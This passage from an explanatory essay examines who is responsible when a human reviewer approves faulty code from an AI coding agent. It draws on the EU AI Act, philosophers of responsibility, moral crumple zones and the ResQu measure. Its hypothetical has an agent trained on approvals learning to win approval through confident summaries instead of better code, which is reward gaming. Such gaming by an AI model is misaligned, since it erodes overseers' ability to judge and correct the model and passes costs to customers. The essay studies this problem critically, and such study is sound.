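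Under the original Act, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the start to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, Article 14 therefore doesn't yet bind anyone.

Article 14's list covers information and authority better than it covers errors. Staying aware of over-reliance is a weak safeguard, because people in Glickman and Sharot's experiments misjudged how much a biased algorithm had influenced them. A company could also meet the list with a well-trained overseer who has a stop button but approves everything, because Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do and doesn't require anyone to test whether they catch errors. Article 15 comes closer to addressing the reward loop, because it requires developers of high-risk systems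 that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police, migration and border uses. The second confirmation adds less protection if both people learned what a match looks like from the same system, because they are then likely to accept the same false matches.

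## Who is responsible for what the pair does

Even well-designed oversight lets some faults through. Someone then has to repair the damage, someone has to pay for it, and someone may have to take the blame, but they need not be the same person. A reviewer who approves a faulty code change helps to cause the resulting harm but may have done nothing wrong. A company may have to pay compensation for harm that nobody in it could have prevented. The philosophers in this section mostly discuss moral responsibility, meaning who deserves blame. They usually have self-driving cars or military robots in mind, so applying their views to an overseer whose verdicts train the AI is an inference.

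### The responsibility gap

List uses the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap. A gap exists when an agent that cannot itself be responsible does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Suppose the coding agent writes a function that overcharges customers. The reviewer read the function with reasonable care, the employer allowed enough time, and the agent's developer tested the agent properly. If we would have blamed a human programmer for writing that function, there seems to be a responsibility gap.

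The third condition rules out many ordinary bugs. Even careful programmers make rounding mistakes, and if we would have excused the programmer for one, no blame is left unassigned.

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines make responsibility gaps unavoidable, because their makers cannot predict what the machines will do after they have learned. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, replies that unpredictability doesn't excuse anyone by itself. A person who chooses to use a dangerous device that runs on random numbers is responsible for the harm it does, because they knew they couldn't predict what it would do. List agrees that unpredictability alone is not enough, but still thinks gaps can occur.

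### Partner or instrument

Nyholm argues that these machines seldom act alone. A self-driving car pursues a goal, follows traffic rules and defers to a person who can take over. He compares it to a small child who rakes leaves because a parent asked, and whose work the parent checks. That child is collaborating with the parent, even if the child does all the raking, whereas a child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting independently. The car is also collaborating, because people choose its destination, supervise it and update its software.

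Nyholm thinks that in a collaboration of this kind, whoever starts, supervises and manages the work is responsible. If an adult takes a child along to rob a bank and the child holds the gun, we blame the adult. He applies this to two crashes from 2016. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus, Google accepted some of the responsibility, which fits because its engineers monitor and update the car. When a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry, killing the man inside, Tesla insisted that its customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks this makes sense if the driver is actively supervising.

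Nyholm also argued that a car is not a responsible agent because it cannot defend its choices or change them in response to criticism. A coding agent in late 2026 can do something much like both, so it differs less clearly from a responsible agent. But people still set its tasks and can stop it, which is Nyholm's main reason for holding them responsible. He accepts that there could be real gaps in responsibility if people lost control of a machine. An absorbed overseer is an intermediate case, because they can still press "reject" but the agent's work has shaped when they do. By Nyholm's reasoning, we should then hold responsible the people who can still change the loop, such as those who run the training.

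Sebastian Köhler accepts that these machines act under supervision but denies that they collaborate with anyone. Collaboration requires a shared intention, and a passenger who wants to get home can use a car that aims to reach an address without either of them intending that they travel together. Köhler therefore treats the machine as an agent that is also an instrument, and points out that people have long used animals this way. Whoever trains a police dog must train it well enough for the job and warn the buyer of the risks, and the officer who handles it must keep it away from bystanders.

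Köhler also argues that if nobody can predict what an armed robot will do, using it is reckless and the user is to blame. If the maker and the user both took proper care and a small remaining risk led to harm, Köhler considers the harm an accident and thinks no one should look for a culprit.

Nyholm and Köhler both hold the people involved responsible, so their dispute affects what those people owed more than which people are responsible. Nyholm focuses on who directed the work, and Köhler on who took enough care. Köhler's comparison needs an addition when a reviewer's verdicts are used to reward the agent, because the reviewer then helps to train the agent as well as using it. A handler who rewards a dog for snapping at strangers deserves blame when it bites one, provided the handler could see what the rewards were teaching. A code reviewer often can't see this, and may not know that their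 verdicts are used in training. The duty to find out what the verdicts are teaching the agent therefore falls mainly on whoever runs the training.

### Several people who are not a team

De Jong (2019) objects, in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, that finding the people involved does not settle how to divide responsibility among them. Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands how it works. These may be different people. In the coding example, the reviewer could have stopped the change, but the agent follows preferences it learned from several reviewers. The employer receives the customers' complaints, and the developer knows most about how the agent works.

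These people may not be working together either. A driver who chooses a destination and a programmer who writes the car's navigation software have never met and may want different things, so it is hard to hold them jointly responsible in the way we might hold two people who planned a robbery together. De Jong adds that blaming everyone a little may add up to less blame than the harm seems to deserve. She draws on John Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody but there is no suitable person to punish. Deciding who should pay for the harm is usually easier than deciding whom to punish.

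The worry that individual shares of blame add up to too little assumes that blame should grow with the harm, which is disputed. If blame depends only on how badly each person behaved, three small lapses each deserve mild criticism even when the result is terrible, and no blame is missing. De Jong's practical point holds on either view. If an employer and a developer never agreed who would check the effects of training, each may reasonably have believed that the other was doing it.

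### Blaming the company or the AI

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List argues that the company itself should be held responsible in such a case, and that an AI system might one day be held responsible for its actions in the same way.

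On List's account, an agent can be responsible only if it can judge what is right and wrong and respond to that judgement. It must also have control over its choice and the information it needs to judge it. A company can meet these conditions through its procedures, for example with a compliance department that can stop a sale. List sees no reason in principle why an AI could not meet them too. Language models in late 2026 can discuss at length whether an action would be wrong, which covers part of the first condition. It is harder to establish that they reliably act on such judgements, because a model can explain a rule well and then break it.

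Until AI systems meet the conditions, List would let companies use autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if somebody else takes full responsibility for it and has the money or insurance to pay for harm. He also suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays even if they were not at fault. Otherwise a company could hand its riskiest decisions to an AI and then blame the algorithm.

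Da Silva objects to these conclusions in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*. He argues that requiring moral judgement could keep a medical program off the market even though it makes fewer mistakes than doctors, and that regulators can monitor and withdraw such a program without asking whether it is a moral agent. Strict liability, in his view, puts the cost on people who, by List's own assumption, were not fully responsible. A company's directors at least agreed to answer for the company, but nobody has an equivalent relationship to an AI. At least in medicine, Da Silva would prefer an insurance scheme that pays injured people without finding anyone at fault.

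His objection works well against blaming someone merely to fill a gap, but less well against making someone pay. A company that profits from an AI can reduce the AI's risks and spread the cost over its customers, and requiring it to pay does not imply that it did anything wrong. No-fault insurance would also compensate the injured, but it encourages safer design only if companies with riskier systems pay higher premiums.

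### Groups of people and AIs

The responsible agent might also be a group with both human and AI members. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, argues that a company can deserve blame because its members understand moral matters and the company can act on that understanding. If AIs take over some of the jobs, the remaining people can still provide this moral understanding. But Storrs-Fox thinks the group is to blame for a particular action only if people played an appropriate part in bringing it about, and leaves open which parts would count.

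Storrs-Fox argues that the human members may not form a group of their own that could be blamed, even if blaming only them might seem simpler. A company's left-handed employees don't usually have goals or take actions as a group, because only the larger organisation coordinates them. If AIs replaced all the right-handed employees, the left-handed ones wouldn't become an agent just because they were the only people left.

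On this view, if an AI writes a code change and the reviewer approves whatever the AI presents, people may have played too small a part for the company to be blameworthy for that change. A company could then reduce its blame by removing people from its decisions. One reply to this objection is to blame the company for removing them, since people presumably made that earlier decision.

The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson went further in 2009, arguing that when a person and a device carry out an act together, the agent is the combination, and the combination as a whole is responsible. Mäkelä and Hakli argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) that even a robot with every capacity that responsibility normally requires would not be responsible, because its history as an engineered product would undermine its autonomy. Their later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*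 (2019), extends the question to hybrid groups of people and devices. List describes it as an argument against holding either robots or collective agents responsible.

If an agent's history can undermine its responsibility, the same might be true of an absorbed overseer, whose standards came partly from the AI. But unlike a robot, whose character an engineer decides before it can object, the overseer was a competent adult before meeting the AI and could have asked for an outside check. The overseer has a better excuse if the change was too slow to notice and nobody had warned them that it could happen.

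### The moral crumple zone

People often blame whoever was nearest to a failure. Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*, and Passi and Singh use the term in their work on oversight. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for something they had limited power to control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

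In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant turned off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing, and part of the core melted. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in one of the main tanks, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Newspapers nevertheless reported that human error was the main cause.

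In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted automatic braking, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver was looking down shortly before the crash. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

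A person in a moral crumple zone may still have done something wrong. The safety driver may have been watching television on her phone. But people are bad at the job Uber had given her, which was to watch a machine that usually works and take over within seconds when it doesn't. An inquiry that examines only her mistake does nothing to change that job for the next safety driver.

Elish also describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. The press blamed the computer rather than the operators, who had no way of telling that the machine had malfunctioned. Months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about the case. Elish concludes that a moral crumple zone is most likely to form straight after a widely reported accident, and that it is more likely if the operator appeared able to prevent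 the harm.

A code reviewer appears to be in that position. The company's records show who approved the change and when, but the decision to train the agent on approvals may appear only in the minutes of a meeting two years earlier, so anyone who starts from the approval record will reach the reviewer first.

### What each description hides

Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, argue that responsibility arises within relationships and that we cannot assign it to separate human or digital actors. They describe a boy with compulsive handwashing whose family is offered a wristband that detects stress. His therapists depend on sensor data whose processing they barely understand, his parents must decide whether to trust it, and none of them controls how a company might use the data later.

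In *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues reach a similar view by a different argument. Theories of individual responsibility require a person who caused the outcome and knew what would happen, while theories of collective responsibility require members who know they belong to a group and intend the outcome. Large systems of people and AIs may contain neither. Lyreskog and colleagues therefore put less weight on blame for the past and more on what people owe each other in future.

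This is a good way to plan improvements, but it is less help to someone who has already lost money. An incident report might conclude that "the reviewer-agent system approved a faulty change". That may accurately describe how the pair behaved, but it omits both the reviewer, who may have been careless or may have been given an impossible job, and the person at the developer who chose approvals as the reward. The pair cannot refund a customer or change its own training, so the report has to name people who can.

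Describing everyone separately can also hide the harm their decisions cause together. Suppose the reviewer spent the eight minutes that company policy recommends, and the manager who wrote the policy had copied it from similar companies. The developer trained the agent on approvals because others in the industry did. The staff who prepared the training data removed the reviewers' comments to protect privacy. Each decision is defensible, and nobody has made a mistake as large as the combined result, which is an agent that overcharges customers by a penny on each of two million invoices a month, or £20,000 a month in total.

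The company is the best candidate for the remaining responsibility, if it meets List and Pettit's conditions for a group agent. It brought these decisions together, and it could have compared the rising approvals with its customers' complaints. Holding the company responsible doesn't require treating the reviewer and the AI as one agent, and it doesn't excuse any individual who was careless.

### Measuring the human's share

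A person in a moral crumple zone receives more blame than their influence would justify, so it would help to measure that influence. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human's unique share of an outcome as

share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome and Y is what the AI contributed, such as its recommendation. H(Z) is the entropy of the outcome, its uncertainty in bits. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. The human's share is 0 if the AI's recommendation always determines the outcome, and 1 if knowing the recommendation doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all.

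Suppose an AI checks code and recommends approval half the time. The human reviewer has the final word and overrides both kinds of recommendation equally often. The outcomes then also divide evenly, so H(Z) is exactly one bit. Once we know the recommendation, the only uncertainty is whether the reviewer overrode it. If that happens with probability p, the share is

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

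| Recommendations the reviewer overrides | Human's share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0% | 0 |

Douer and Meyer applied their measure to an imagined weapon that identifies targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. They assumed a rational operator who knows how good the machine is and gives its advice the right weight. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator, by a standard measure, at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20 per cent. The result was the same whether the operator had to approve each attack or could only stop it. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a person in the loop can be misleading, because the person may carry the legal responsibility while having hardly any effect.

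The measure doesn't reflect the quality of the human's decisions. A reviewer who tosses a coin overrides half the recommendations and gets a share of 1. A reviewer who reverses every recommendation gets 0, because the recommendation still predicts the outcome perfectly. The measure also gives every decision the same weight, so a reviewer who overrides one recommendation in a hundred scores 0.08 even if following that recommendation would have bankrupted a customer.

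The result also depends on what the analyst includes in Y. Suppose the coding agent submits all its changes for approval, half with confident summaries and half with plain ones, and an absorbed reviewer approves exactly the changes with confident summaries. The reviewer's share is 1 if Y records only that the agent submitted a change, but 0 if Y also records the tone of the summary. A company that leaves the summaries out of Y would conclude that this reviewer decides everything.

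Douer and Meyer's formula assumes that the person and the machine behave in stable ways, an assumption that fails in a reward loop. Suppose a reviewer's overrides fall from 10 to 1 per cent over a year, reducing their calculated share of responsibility from 0.47 to 0.08. The reviewer may have stopped checking, or the agent may have learned from the earlier overrides. In the second case, the reviewer's judgement still affects the outcome through the agent's weights, but the formula counts that effect as the AI's. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation over time when a system is changing, but the results would be the same in both cases. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a follow-up, describes its own use of the measure as a first step and a proof of concept.

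A small share does not excuse a reviewer who could have checked. Suppose two reviewers approve everything the AI recommends. One has ten minutes for each change, a copy of the customer's contract and the authority to refuse. The other has thirty seconds and sees only the AI's summary. Both have a share of 0, but only the first neglected a duty. The share measures what a person contributed on average, while negligence is failing to contribute what they should have. If a low share were an excuse, reviewers could avoid blame by not reading the changes. A low share is better treated as a reason to find out why the person had so little influence and who could have given them more.

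### One bad code change

Suppose the invoice change from the earlier example rounds each line before adding, but the customer's contract now requires the company to add first and then round. Three items at 33.6 pence come to 102 pence instead of 101. The reviewer approves the change, it goes into use, and thousands of customers pay too much. An outside developer supplies the agent and trains each new version on the company's verdicts.

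| Party | What it owed | What would increase its blame | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | To check code that handles money against the contract, and to pass on anything they couldn't judge | They had time and the contract, but approved the change unread | They had reported that the workload made proper checking impossible |
| Employer | To give reviewers time, information and the authority to refuse, and to compare approvals with complaints | It set the pace and ignored warnings | It had tested its reviewers with planted faults, and they did well |
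| Developer | To test whether training on approvals makes the code better or only easier to approve, and to report the result | Its tests showed approvals rising while errors did not fall, and it said nothing | It measured errors separately and told the employer about the agent's weaknesses |

Now suppose the employer expected 120 reviews in an eight-hour day, which leaves four minutes for each, although reviewing payment code takes ten. The reviewer had complained twice. The developer's tests had shown that approvals were rising faster than quality, but the developer did not tell the employer. The reviewer then deserves little blame, because the employer mostly caused their failure. The employer deserves more, because it knew about the workload and could have changed it. The developer deserves blame for withholding the test results, which would have warned the employer not to trust a rising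 approval rate.

The philosophers' disagreements make less difference here than one might expect. Nyholm and Köhler would both look for responsibility among these three parties, and List would add that the employer is responsible as a company, not only through its managers. For Storrs-Fox, it would matter whether the reviewer's four minutes gave a person a real part in the decision. If all three parties had taken proper care, Köhler would call the overcharge an accident, and Da Silva would want the customers refunded even if no one was at fault.

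Under contract law, the company would normally have to refund whatever customers paid above the agreed price, whoever or whatever wrote the code. If a customer sued for negligence instead, the company would usually be liable for its employee's mistake, because English law and many other legal systems hold employers responsible for what employees do in the course of their work. One scholar who reviewed List's paper suggested that courts could treat an AI similarly. A company would then be liable when its AI acted unreasonably in pursuing the company's purposes, even if the AI had no understanding of right and wrong.

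The EU's revised Product Liability Directive would not help these customers, because it covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not a purely financial loss such as an overcharge. It would matter if the same rounding fault, in software that calculates insulin doses, injured a patient. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer has to compensate a person harmed by a defect even if the manufacturer took every reasonable care. This is close to the strict liability that List proposes and Da Silva criticises, though it falls on the manufacturer and not on whoever uses the product.

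The injured patient would not have to show which person made the mistake. The manufacturer would owe the full amount even if an outside contractor had also been careless, and it could not exclude its liability in the small print. If technical complexity made the defect excessively difficult to prove, a court could presume the defect existed once the patient had shown that it was likely. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after it goes on sale.

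It is less clear whether the patient could claim from the developer of the coding agent. The agent wrote the faulty code but is not part of the dosing software, and a court would have to decide whether a defect in the agent had caused the injury. The company that sold the software could try to recover its losses from the developer, but that would depend mainly on the contract between them. A company that buys a coding agent should therefore settle in that contract who tests what the agent learns from approvals, who sees the results, and who pays if nobody runs the test.
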